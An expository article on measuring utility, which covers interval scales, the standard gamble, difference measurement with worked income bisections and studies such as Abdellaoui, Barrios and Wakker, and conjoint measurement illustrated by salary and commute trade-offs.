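# Measuring utility from judged differences and from trade-offs: difference measurement, conjoint measurement and conjoint analysis

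## Why utility needs more than a ranking

Utility measurement assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are for a person. The outcomes may be incomes, states of health or whole ways of living. The numbers are used mostly in decisions where someone has to weigh one benefit against another, such as which treatments a health service should pay for or whether cleaner air justifies its cost. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, treats utility as a measure of how far an outcome achieves a person's goals. He adds that utility should be an interval measure, so that it makes sense to compare one difference in utility with another, a requirement that causes much of the difficulty in the field.

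Life-satisfaction scores may or may not meet this requirement. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". If a person answers 6 one year, 7 the next and 8 the year after, we can tell that she moved up twice, but not whether the second step did her as much good as the first. Researchers who average the scores still treat the steps as equal, and so do supporters of the WELLBY, a proposed unit for policy appraisal that weights each year of life by its satisfaction score.

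Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, tried to measure what the steps are worth. They gave 297 people in the UK short descriptions of five lives, labelled A to E, and asked how satisfied the person living each life would be. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants also chose between the lives in an imagined medical decision. For example, they could have life C for certain or take a risk that would lead to B if it went well and D if it went badly. The chance of the bad result started at 1 in 2. Participants who refused were then offered 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million, until they accepted.

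If C lay exactly halfway between D and B in utility, an even chance of D or B would be as good as C. Of the participants who could decide, 74% wanted better odds than that. The median answer was to refuse a 1 in 2 chance of ending up with D but accept a 1 in 5 chance, and Cooper and colleagues put the break-even point for that answer at a chance of about 0.32. There, the fall from C to D, weighted by 0.32, balances the rise from C to B, weighted by 0.68, so the fall must be 0.68/0.32 times as large as the rise. The step from 4 to 6 is therefore worth about 2.2 times the step from 6 to 8.

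The figure is coarse, since anyone whose true ratio lay between 1 and 4 would have stopped at the same rung. But the other three personal gambles in the series have the same median, and because neighbouring gambles have lives in common, they can be combined into a single scale. A participant who stopped at that rung every time would value the step from 2 to 4 at about ten times the step from 8 to 10.

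Frijters and Krekel, who advocate life satisfaction as a policy measure, summarise the argument that a line from 0 to 10 encourages people to space their answers evenly, so that the step from 8 to 9 feels as big as the step from 3 to 4. Cooper and colleagues answer that even if satisfaction is evenly spaced, equal amounts of it need not be equally valuable. Their own inference is also open to doubt, because people tend to dread losses and give small probabilities too much weight, and both habits would make the lower steps look bigger than they are. An earlier study by Peasgood and colleagues, which had people trade length of life against satisfaction with it, found a milder curve of the same general shape. The steps are probably unequal, but nobody has established by how much.

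The inequality matters for national averages. Mean life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that half the participants would find a guaranteed 6.80 better than a random place in the actual distribution.

### A ranking and an interval scale

A ranking shows which outcomes a person prefers, but not how much she prefers them. Preferences need to meet only weak conditions to form a ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, numbers can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means she can compare every pair of options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

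Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking, so comparing their averages is meaningless. In the encyclopedia's example, one pair of options is numbered 2 and 4 and another is numbered 0 and 5, so the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the top option's number from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking the same but raises the second pair's average to 5, which puts it ahead.

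An interval scale fixes the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the order. Its zero and its unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose three outcomes P, Q and R have utilities of 1, 4 and 6:

| Change to the numbers | P | Q | R | Gap from P to Q | Gap from Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Add 10 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiply by 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
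| Square | 1 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 20 |

Adding 10 moves the zero and multiplying by 5 changes the unit, but the gap from P to Q stays one and a half times the gap from Q to R. Squaring keeps the outcomes in order but makes the gap from Q to R the larger one, so the squares rank the outcomes correctly but don't show correctly how much this person prefers one to another. In general, if u is an interval scale of someone's utility, then so is u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other transformation of u is.

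### What a representation theorem delivers

A representation theorem justifies treating numbers as an interval scale. In *Measurement*, Narens and Luce (1986) divide the mathematical work into two parts. The first proves that if observations, such as a person's comparisons, meet certain conditions, some assignment of numbers represents them. The second, the uniqueness theorem, establishes how much two such assignments can differ.

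Mass is the classic case. A pan balance orders objects by weight, and putting two objects in the same pan combines them. In the late nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz showed that if the ordering and the combining obey certain plausible rules, we can assign numbers to the objects so that heavier ones get larger numbers and the number for two objects together is the sum of their numbers. Any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor, as kilograms differ from pounds. Mass is therefore measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and an arbitrary unit.

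Two outcomes cannot be physically combined the way two weights can be placed together in the pan of a balance. Because psychology lacked such an operation, the majority of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declared in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. That verdict has not held up, because later theorems rely on richer comparisons instead of physical combination. A person may compare gambles, say which of two differences is larger, or rank options that vary on two attributes at once, as in the theory of Luce and Tukey (1964). Under suitable conditions, each kind of comparison yields an interval scale.

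Narens and Luce separate necessary conditions, which must hold if the numbers exist, from "structural" conditions, which restrict the theorem to sets of objects rich enough for the proof to work. Transitivity is a necessary condition, so a person whose preferences really run in a circle has no utility scale of this kind. If a structural condition fails, the numbers may still exist.

A theorem of this sort applies to people only if their comparisons satisfy its conditions, and experiments must test whether they do. Asking people for numbers directly does not avoid the problem. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had people assign numbers to sensations and took the results to form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce object that intuition is not enough to establish this, and that the claim needs an explicit model of the process that produces the numbers.

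### Why decisions depend on differences

Suppose a health service can cure either 10 people of a severe condition or 20 people of a milder one. Knowing which condition is worse is not enough to decide whom to treat. Health economists usually give death a utility of 0 and normal health a utility of 1. If the severe condition has a utility of 0.4 on this scale, curing it gains 0.6 per person, or 6 for the 10 people. If the milder condition has a utility of 0.8, curing it gains 0.2 per person, or 4 for the 20 people, so the service does more good by treating the severe cases. But if the milder condition has a utility of 0.6, the 20 cures gain 8 and the service should treat the milder cases instead, even though the ranking of the conditions has not changed.

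In general the 10 cures do more good than the 20 when

(1 − u(severe)) / (1 − u(mild)) > 2.

The left-hand side is a ratio of two utility differences. Subtraction cancels the analyst's choice of zero and division cancels the unit, so an interval scale is enough to settle the choice, but a ranking is not. The person trade-off, one of the methods examined in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001), uses the same calculation in reverse. Respondents say how many people cured of the milder condition would equal 10 people cured of the worse one. An answer of 30 implies that the utility difference for the worse condition is three times that for the milder one.

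For a single person, equal gains in utility should be equally preferable wherever on the scale they begin, a property that *Comparing increments in utility of health. An individual-based approach* takes from the health economist George Torrance. Adding up gains across patients also requires assuming that 0.2 gained by one patient counts for as much as 0.2 gained by another, and an interval scale does not justify that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two people with identical preferences, even over gambles, although the options range from a living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Baron and colleagues asked each respondent to judge how the conditions would affect the average person. This lets one person make all the comparisons, but adding up gains across patients still requires the same moral assumption.

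### Expected utility and the standard gamble

One way to find the differences is to look at the risks a person would take. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in the 1940s. In their theory, people prefer the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

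Suppose someone choosing between jobs finds a sure salary of $70,000 exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of $120,000 and a 40% chance of $40,000. If we set the utility of $40,000 at 0 and that of $120,000 at 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so $70,000 also has a utility of 0.6. Raising the salary from $40,000 to $70,000 therefore adds 0.6 to this person's utility, while the next $50,000 adds only 0.4. The gamble pays $88,000 on average, so she would give up $18,000 of average income to avoid the risk.

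A standard gamble is a question used to find this break-even probability. In medicine, the respondent usually chooses between having a health condition for certain and taking a gamble between normal health and death. The condition's utility is the probability of normal health at which the respondent is indifferent between the two options.

The method assumes the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third is continuity: for any outcome between the best and the worst, some mixture of those two is equally good. The fourth is independence: if two gambles share a result with the same probability, that result should not affect the preference between them. If preferences over gambles meet all four conditions, the expected value of some utility function represents them, and that function is unique up to the choice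 of zero and unit.

Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first preference implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500). The second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both.

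The standard gamble has the same difficulty, because it always compares a certain outcome with a risky one. Baron argued in 1997 that people give certain outcomes too much weight and also distort other probabilities, so the measured utility of a health condition changes with the probabilities in the question. The calculation of 0.6 for the $70,000 salary is valid only for a person who weighs risks by expected utility, so it fails for people with the Allais preferences, even if those preferences are reasonable, as some theorists argue.

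### Asking directly, and what the numbers are for

On an analog scale, respondents place each condition on a line with defined ends, such as normal health and death, without considering gambles. Baron and colleagues told their subjects that distances on the line should reflect differences between the conditions, so that two units meant twice as great a difference as one. This instruction makes a rating a claim about utility, but it is not clear that people follow it. In a study by Ubel and colleagues, respondents' ratings implied that a pea-sized cyst on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month is 8% as bad as death.

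Researchers who accept that making decisions requires knowing differences in utility still disagree about how to measure them. Some think people can judge these differences directly, a position Baron defends with reservations. Conjoint measurement assumes that the differences can be inferred from trade-offs between attributes, without anyone having to judge them. A more minimal view is that utility numbers need only predict choices.

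The austere view fits most naturally with revealed preference theory, popular among economists, which identifies preference with choice or the disposition to choose. The analyst then need not make any claim about what goes on in people's heads, but the numbers may not describe what is good for a person by her own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that preferences can satisfy the axioms of expected utility and still be quite disconnected from a person's actual desires. It nevertheless favours reading the utility function as a guide to those desires, on the ground that this best explains why the representation works. Baron defines utility by the achievement of goals, so for him the utility function must be connected to what a person desires.

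Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding* (2024, fifth edition) covers these methods in two chapters. Chapter 14, on utility measurement, covers the analog scale, difference measurement, standard gambles, and time and person trade-offs, in that order. Chapter 15, on decision analysis and values, covers conjoint measurement and conjoint analysis. Baron lists conjoint measurement first among the theoretical issues in multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that scores options on several attributes, and covers conjoint analysis after discussing attribute weights.

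## Measuring utility by judging differences

In difference measurement, the respondent judges which of two gaps between outcomes is larger, and the analyst builds a scale from the answers without using gambles. In an exercise for students at the University of Pennsylvania, Baron described two gaps in yearly income, one from $40,000 to $X and the other from $X to $120,000. He asked which gap would have more effect on "what is important to you" in life at 30, and varied X from $50,000 to $90,000. The wording follows from his definition of utility, since it directs students to their goals rather than to the money itself.

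The health service's choice between 10 severe cases and 20 milder ones depended on the relative size of two differences, so it makes sense to ask about differences. Gambles also involve probabilities, and it is hard to separate people's utilities from how they perceive the odds. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and his co-author Muriel Winet made this point about a betting experiment by Mosteller and Nogee in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955). They explained that the bets measure utility if we assume that people took the stated odds at face value, but measure how people perceived the odds if we assume instead that utility is proportional to money.

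Suppes and Winet thought that judging differences need not involve introspection, but they were willing to defend introspection where it did. In fields such as welfare economics, they saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". Their main contribution was to work out the conditions such judgments must satisfy to yield a scale.

### The conditions for a scale

Let ab ≽ cd mean that a person judges the difference between a and b to be at least as large as the difference between c and d. Differences have a direction here: if a is better than b, then ab is positive and ba is negative. The aim is to find a function u such that

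ab ≽ cd if and only if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The 1955 theorem differs slightly because it concerns only the absolute size of each difference. One of its axioms makes the difference between x and y equal to the difference between y and x. That is true of distances, but Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that it would make a person indifferent between moving up and moving down the utility scale. Suppes and other colleagues later published a version that covers differences with a direction and needs five main conditions.

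The person must be able to rank differences. Given any two, she judges one to be at least as large as the other, and her judgments are transitive, so that if ab ≽ cd and cd ≽ ef, then ab ≽ ef.

Reversing two differences must reverse their order, so if ab ≽ cd, then dc ≽ ba. Someone who thinks a rise from $40,000 to $70,000 matters more than a rise from $90,000 to $120,000 must also think a fall from $70,000 to $40,000 is worse than a fall from $120,000 to $90,000.

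Adjoining differences must add consistently. If ab ≽ a′b′ and bc ≽ b′c′, then ac ≽ a′c′. This condition lets us add utility differences by laying them end to end, just as we add masses by putting two objects in the same pan.

For any outcomes a and b, there must be a midpoint t such that the difference between a and t equals the difference between t and b. Suppes and Winet compare this to laboratory experiments in which people pick a tone halfway between two others. Incomes easily satisfy this structural condition, but a short list of health conditions may not.

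Finally, no difference may be infinitely larger than another. A finite number of steps, each no bigger than the smaller difference, must be enough to cover the larger one. This "Archimedean" condition excludes a person who thinks avoiding death matters more than relieving any number of headaches.

If a person's judgments meet these conditions, a suitable u exists and is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this uniqueness depends on our decision to represent the judgments by subtraction. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, so that the two steps are equal. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 fit the same judgments if we compare ratios instead of differences, since 2/1 = 4/2. Subtraction is the natural choice when the question was about differences, but the answers do not require it.

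### A worked bisection

Suppose we ask the person who was choosing between jobs for the income that splits the range from $40,000 to $120,000 into two equally important differences. She says $70,000. If the ends have utilities of 0 and 1, $70,000 has a utility of 0.5. We then ask her to split each half the same way, and she gives $53,000 and $92,000.

| Income | Utility | Increase from the income above |
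|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 | |
| $53,000 | 0.25 | $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 0.5 | $17,000 |
| $92,000 | 0.75 | $22,000 |
| $120,000 | 1 | $28,000 |

Outcomes separated by equal steps of utility, like these five incomes, form a standard sequence. Her utility function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Her income must rise by a little under a third for each step.

Her first three answers could not have contradicted one another, because each fixed a new number. A fourth question provides a check: is the difference between $53,000 and $70,000 as important as the difference between $70,000 and $92,000? According to the scale, both are 0.25. Suppose she says that the lower difference is larger. She has already said that it equals the difference between $40,000 and $53,000, and that the difference between $70,000 and $92,000 equals the difference between $92,000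 and $120,000. Both lower differences would then be larger than both upper ones, so the whole difference between $40,000 and $70,000 would have to be larger than that between $70,000 and $120,000. But she began by calling those two equal, so no assignment of utilities fits all four answers.

Even if she passes the check, her judged differences give $70,000 a utility of 0.5, whereas the standard gamble gave it 0.6. A supporter of difference measurement would say that the gamble mixes the value of income with her feelings about risk. A sceptic would reply that the gamble at least involves a choice.

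### The ordinalist objection

Economists discovered early in the twentieth century that they could explain consumer demand using only rankings of goods. Ordinalism, the view that utility should represent only a ranking, became standard. Vilfredo Pareto, who did most to establish it, noticed that a person might be able to compare one change in a basket of goods with another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. When Oskar Lange revived the idea in 1934, R. G. D. Allen objected that it "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". The idea could be supported only by introspection or by asking other people about their experience.

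Franz Alt proved in 1936 that comparisons of differences can yield a scale. A serious objection is that these comparisons may not correspond to anything beyond what people say, a possibility his theorem does not rule out. If someone says that two pay rises are equally important to her, an observer has no obvious way to find out whether she is wrong.

Baccelli and Mongin reply by separating three claims that ordinalists tend to treat as one: that utility only represents preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices can reveal only such rankings. In their reconstruction, Suppes accepted only the first claim, holding that preferences also differ in strength and that choices can reveal these differences.

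Suppes and Winet illustrate this with a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of roughly equal price. The experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer. She can then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, we can infer that

u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) ≥ u(blender) − u(waxer).

A series of such trades would let us compare every difference with every other without asking about her feelings. In another version, a man pays to exchange one good for a better one, and a larger payment indicates a larger difference. The payments must rise with the utility differences but need not be proportional to them.

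The trades reveal differences in utility only if the goods neither complement nor substitute for each other, as Suppes and Winet acknowledge. Whichever trade she makes, the housewife ends up with two appliances, so she is choosing between a waffle iron with a waxer and a toaster with a blender. If she also had a mixer, a blender might add little, and her reluctance to trade for it would reflect the combination rather than the blender alone. The version with payments likewise assumes that her ranking of amounts of money does not depend on which goods she holds.

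Another difficulty is that she would have to be forced to choose when both trades would make her worse off. Baccelli and Mongin answer that experiments often put people in artificial situations. Alternatively, the experimenter can offer the opposite trades, which are improvements, and use the reversal condition to infer how she ranks the original ones.

They are less impressed by Suppes's other ways of getting differences from choices. Utility differences inferred from gambles may reflect attitudes to risk, as R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had argued. How often a person chooses one option over another also does not measure how strongly she prefers it. Leonard Savage imagined a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary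 one. If frequencies measured strength of preference, two small differences would add up to a large one.

These criticisms do not undermine the appliance trades, but the trades show only that choices could in principle reveal differences in utility. Ten years later, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility this way.

### Judged differences and risky choices

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, think that attempts to define strength of preference through side payments and the like are circular. They instead measured utility both from judgments and from choices and checked whether the results agreed. They interviewed 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, France, and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The sums were hypothetical and in French francs, then about six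 to the dollar.

For the choice-based measure, they used the tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996. A student compared two gambles. One offered a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other offered a 1/3 chance of a larger sum, t₁, and otherwise 1,000. The experimenters varied t₁ until the student was indifferent between the gambles. They then replaced the 5,000 francs in the first gamble with t₁, found the sum t₂ in the second that made the student indifferent again, and continued in this way up to t₆.

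The sums form a standard sequence even if people distort probabilities. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, allows for this by replacing the probability p of the better result with a weight, w(p). The value of a gamble with results x and y, where x is better, is then w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y). Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. Writing w for the weight of a 1/3 chance, indifference between the first two gambles means that

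w·u(t₁) + (1 − w)·u(1,000) = w·u(5,000) + (1 − w)·u(2,000),

which we can rearrange as

u(t₁) − u(5,000) = ((1 − w)/w) · (u(2,000) − u(1,000)).

The right-hand side does not contain t₁ or 5,000, so it stays the same when we move on to t₂, t₃ and the rest. Every step therefore adds the same utility, whatever value w has for that student. The method has since become common in research on probability weighting, as *Experience and rationality under risk* notes.

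For the direct measure, students judged whether a change from 5,000 francs to t₁ was more or less important than a change from t₁ to some higher sum. The experimenters looked for the higher sum, s₂, that made the two changes equally important, and found the later sums, up to s₆, in the same way. The mean answers were as follows.

| Steps above 5,000 francs | Tradeoff method | Judged differences |
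|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the tradeoff method) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The difference between the methods was not statistically significant at any step, but the judged figures were higher at every step, by about 12% at the last. The students' answers varied so much, with a standard deviation of over 14,000 francs at the sixth step, that the test could have missed a modest difference. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the two starting sums, an error that would stretch the later answers without much affecting the shape of the curve.

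The students' answers might also have agreed only because they used the same rule of thumb for both tasks. To test this, the experimenters gave 34 of the students two more tasks in a different format, in which the students found the sure sum they considered as good as a gamble. The gambles had a 1/3 chance of the better result in one task and a 2/3 chance in the other.

The 1/3 gambles gave much the same utility curve as the first two methods, but the 2/3 gambles did not. On average, 13,329 francs for certain was as good as a 2/3 chance of t₆ with 5,000 francs otherwise. Under expected utility, that sum must have a utility of 2/3, but on the tradeoff scale about 18,000 francs has that utility.

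Probability weighting can account for the discrepancy. Earlier studies had found that people, on average, give a 1/3 chance a weight of about 1/3 but a 2/3 chance a weight of only about 0.51. Using these weights leaves the results of the 1/3 gambles unchanged, but the lower weight for a 2/3 chance reduces the utility of 13,329 francs from 0.67 to 0.51, much closer to its value on the tradeoff scale. When Abdellaoui and colleagues reanalysed the data with these weights, they found no significant differences among the four methods.

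The same explanation would fit the job example. If the woman gives a 60% chance a weight of 0.5, her standard gamble implies a utility of 0.5 for $70,000, just as her direct judgment does. She would then be cautious about the gamble because of how she weighs the odds, not because the higher salary would do less for her than she thinks.

The experiment is good evidence that judged differences are meaningful, but the reconciliation depends on weights taken from other people. It also failed for one method that Abdellaoui and colleagues tried and did not report in full. In that task students gave a probability instead of a sum of money, and correcting for prospect theory made the disagreement worse. The researchers attribute this to a known bias in questions that ask for probabilities. That explanation raises doubts about the standard gamble, which also asks for a probability. In health research,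 however, *QALYs without bias?* reports that a fuller correction reduces the gap between standard gambles and the time trade-off, in which people give up length of life for better health.

An ordinalist could ask why we need the judgments if they agree with choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues answer that judgments are useful where choices are too erratic to measure preferences well. They partly accept the ordinalist's position, since they would rely only on judgments with a firm link to observable choice.

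### A taste for luxuries

Baron looked for a different way to check which measure of utility is better. If utility means achieving one's goals, then the utility of income should depend on what a person wants to buy. Someone who cares little for luxuries has less use for a high income once she can afford the basics, so her utility function should be more concave than that of someone who longs for them. The better measure should reflect this difference more closely.

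In the University of Pennsylvania exercise, students rated more than 30 items by how much each would affect what was important to them in later life, from 0 for no interest to 4 for "absolutely essential". The class put a fast internet connection near the top, and a second car and $30 bottles of wine near the bottom. Baron then measured how steeply each student's ratings fell from the items the class found essential to those it did not. A steep fall indicated little taste for luxuries.

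The students also answered the income questions about differences and a matching set about gambles, in which they chose between a job paying $X and a job with an even chance of paying $40,000 or $120,000. Both sets included a second round with all amounts doubled. Baron scored each student by the share of answers that implied a less concave utility function. Someone whose utility was proportional to income would score between 0.6 and 0.8. The mean was 0.56 for differences and 0.45 for gambles, so the gambles implied more concave utility. Probability weighting of the kind assumed in the Cachan study could produce a gap in this direction.

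Neither score came close to a significant correlation with Baron's measure of the taste for luxuries (0.09 for differences and −0.09 for gambles). Using a different situation, however, Baron had found that judged differences correlated with the taste for luxuries as predicted, while gambles did not correlate with it at all. The two measures differed significantly in that study, which favours judged differences.

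The null result in the class weakens this evidence but does not eliminate it. The income questions were about life at 30 and the luxury questions about old age, when a student may expect to want different things. Concavity must also depend on more than a liking for wine and cars. Still, one success and one failure are weak grounds for preferring judged differences to gambles.

### Ranking differences without an interval scale

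In *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, Gerasimou (2019) accepts that people can compare strengths of preference but doubts that they can do it precisely enough for an interval scale. A parent may prefer school A to school B more than she prefers school C to school D. An interval scale implies that the first preference is some exact multiple of the second, say 1.7 times as strong. Gerasimou finds this as implausible as the idea that people feel such differences with the precision of a professional thermometer.

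He also objects to the condition that intermediate outcomes exist. With four schools to choose from, there is usually no school exactly halfway in value between two others. The known theorem for a finite set of options avoids the problem only by assuming that neighbouring options are equally far apart in value, which is rarely true of schools.

In his theory, a function s(a, b) gives a higher number to a stronger preference for a over b. Differences can still be ranked, and reversing them reverses their order, but they need not add up. He assumes only that if a person prefers a to b and b to c, then s(a, c) is at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c). The woman who failed the bisection check could satisfy this condition while judging each of the lower steps larger than each of the upper ones and the two halves of the range equal.

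Only the order of the numbers in s is meaningful, so any increasing transformation of them would serve as well. Gerasimou shows that an order is enough for some purposes. When two people prefer the same house, for example, it could go to the one who prefers it more, given an assumption about how to compare their scales. But an order is not enough for the health service, which would learn only that curing the severe condition does more for a patient, not whether it does more than twice as much.

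## Measuring utility from trade-offs between attributes

Conjoint measurement derives interval scales from a person's ranking of options that vary on at least two attributes, such as jobs that differ in salary and commuting time. If the ranking meets certain conditions, it yields an interval scale for every attribute at once. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of this result in 1960 for attributes that vary continuously. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently proved a more general version.

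Let (a, x) be a job with salary a and commute x, and let ≽ now mean "at least as good as". The aim is to find functions u and v such that

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) if and only if u(a) + v(x) ≥ u(b) + v(y).

Such a scale is additive, because the utility of a job is the utility of its salary plus the utility of its commute.

An additive scale adds the utilities of goods, not their quantities. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If clothes behaved like weights on a pan balance, adding three pairs of trousers to both sides of the first comparison would make six pairs the better choice. An additive scale can fit both preferences if the second three pairs of trousers add less utility than the three jackets.

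### A standard sequence of salaries

Suppose we ask a job-seeker what a job with a 60-minute commute would have to pay to be as good as one that pays $40,000 with a 40-minute commute. She says $44,000. We then ask what the job with the 60-minute commute would have to pay to match $44,000 with a 40-minute commute, and she says $50,000. When we repeat the question starting from $50,000, she says $59,000.

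Her first answer means that u($40,000) + v(40) = u($44,000) + v(60), which we can rearrange as

u($44,000) − u($40,000) = v(40) − v(60).

The right-hand side is the utility of avoiding 20 extra minutes of travel, which is the same for all three answers. The rises of $4,000, $6,000 and $9,000 therefore add equal utility, and the four salaries form a standard sequence. The tradeoff method in the Cachan experiment works the same way, with a fixed change in a gamble's lower prize instead of the 20 minutes.

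A pay rise can in turn measure commutes. We ask which commute would make $44,000 as good as $40,000 with 60 minutes, and she says 75 minutes. Going from 60 to 75 minutes is therefore as bad for her as going from 40 to 60. If we give $40,000 and 75 minutes a utility of 0 and use the first pay rise as the unit, the jobs have these utilities:

| Salary | 75 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
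| $40,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $44,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $59,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The whole table comes from four answers, and it also predicts comparisons she has not yet made. For example, $50,000 with 75 minutes should be exactly as good to her as $40,000 with 40 minutes.

The zero for each attribute is arbitrary, but the two attributes share a unit, so if we multiply the salary utilities by 10, we must also multiply the commute utilities by 10. The shared unit lets us compare a pay rise with a shorter commute without asking whether pay is "more important" than commuting. Bouyssou and Pirlot call asking this a common and critical mistake, because the answer depends on which salaries and commutes we are comparing.

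### What the ranking must satisfy

The ranking must be complete and transitive, and both attributes must matter to the person. She must rank the salaries in the same order whatever the commute, and the commutes in the same order whatever the salary. This condition, called independence, often fails for goods that go together. For example, most gourmets prefer red wine with beef but white wine with fish. Similarly, someone who prefers pizza to steak may not want pizza two days running. Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes, and would treat variety as a separate attribute.

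Double cancellation is a stricter test. It requires that

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

To see why an additive scale needs this, write the two premises as sums:

u(a) + v(y) ≥ u(b) + v(x)

u(b) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(y)

Adding them puts u(b) and v(y) on both sides. Cancelling these leaves u(a) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(x), which is the conclusion.

The job-seeker finds $50,000 with a 60-minute journey as good as $44,000 with a 40-minute one, and $44,000 with 75 minutes as good as $40,000 with 60. Double cancellation, applied in both directions, then requires her to find $50,000 with 75 minutes as good as $40,000 with 40. Suppose she instead prefers the $40,000 job, because the longer journey would leave her too little of the evening to enjoy the money. Her ranking may still satisfy independence, but no additive scale fits it.

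Two more conditions allow us to build the sequence. Solvability requires that if a 60-minute job is worse than some other job when it pays $42,000 and better when it pays $48,000, some salary in between makes the two jobs equally good. Solvability can hold even if money cannot make up for everything. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm may find no return high enough to make investing in cocaine as good as investing in software. The Archimedean condition, as in difference measurement, rules out infinitely large differences.

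With three or more attributes that matter, double cancellation is no longer a separate requirement. Independence then becomes more demanding, because it covers trade-offs as well as single attributes. The salary that makes up for a longer commute, for instance, must not depend on the amount of holiday. A job-seeker with holiday as a third attribute shows how this does the work. Suppose that, with the same commute, she finds $50,000 with 20 days of holiday as good as $44,000 with 25 days. At 20 days of holiday, $50,000 with 60 minutes is also as good as $44,000 with 40, so five days of holiday must be worth as much to her as cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 40. The following jobs are then all equally good:

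- $50,000, 75 minutes, 20 days
- $44,000, 75 minutes, 25 days
- $40,000, 60 minutes, 25 days
- $40,000, 40 minutes, 20 days

The first and last jobs have the same holiday, so $50,000 with 75 minutes must be as good as $40,000 with 40 minutes. With three attributes, this result follows from independence alone, without the double cancellation that was needed with two.

Solvability matters because a short list of options may not determine the scale. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, a person ranks all six combinations of three levels of one attribute with two levels of another. An additive scale can fit this ranking with the middle level either a third or two-thirds of the way from the worst level to the best, so we cannot tell which of the two it is closer to. A computer can check whether any additive scale fits a finite ranking by treating each preference as an inequality and looking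 for numbers that satisfy them all.

Bouyssou and Pirlot say that decision analysts seldom seem to use standard sequences. Respondents have to judge when they are exactly indifferent between two imaginary options, which is harder than saying which one they prefer, and an error in an early answer affects the later ones.

### Sums and products

A person can pass all these tests without adding the utilities of the attributes. Suppose someone values a job by multiplying one positive number for its salary by another for its commute. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the two numbers ranks jobs in the same order. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that physics uses products by convention, and that their logarithms would be equally satisfactory.

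The two versions give different sizes for the gaps. If three salaries contribute 1, 2 and 4 to the product, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are equal on the conjoint scale, because both double the number. But the person may judge the second step to be twice as large. The conjoint scale is unique only once we decide that attributes combine by addition. Baccelli and Mongin made a similar point about subtraction in difference measurement, though there we at least have a reason to use subtraction, because the questions are about differences. Questions about trade-offs don't give us a similar reason to prefer addition.

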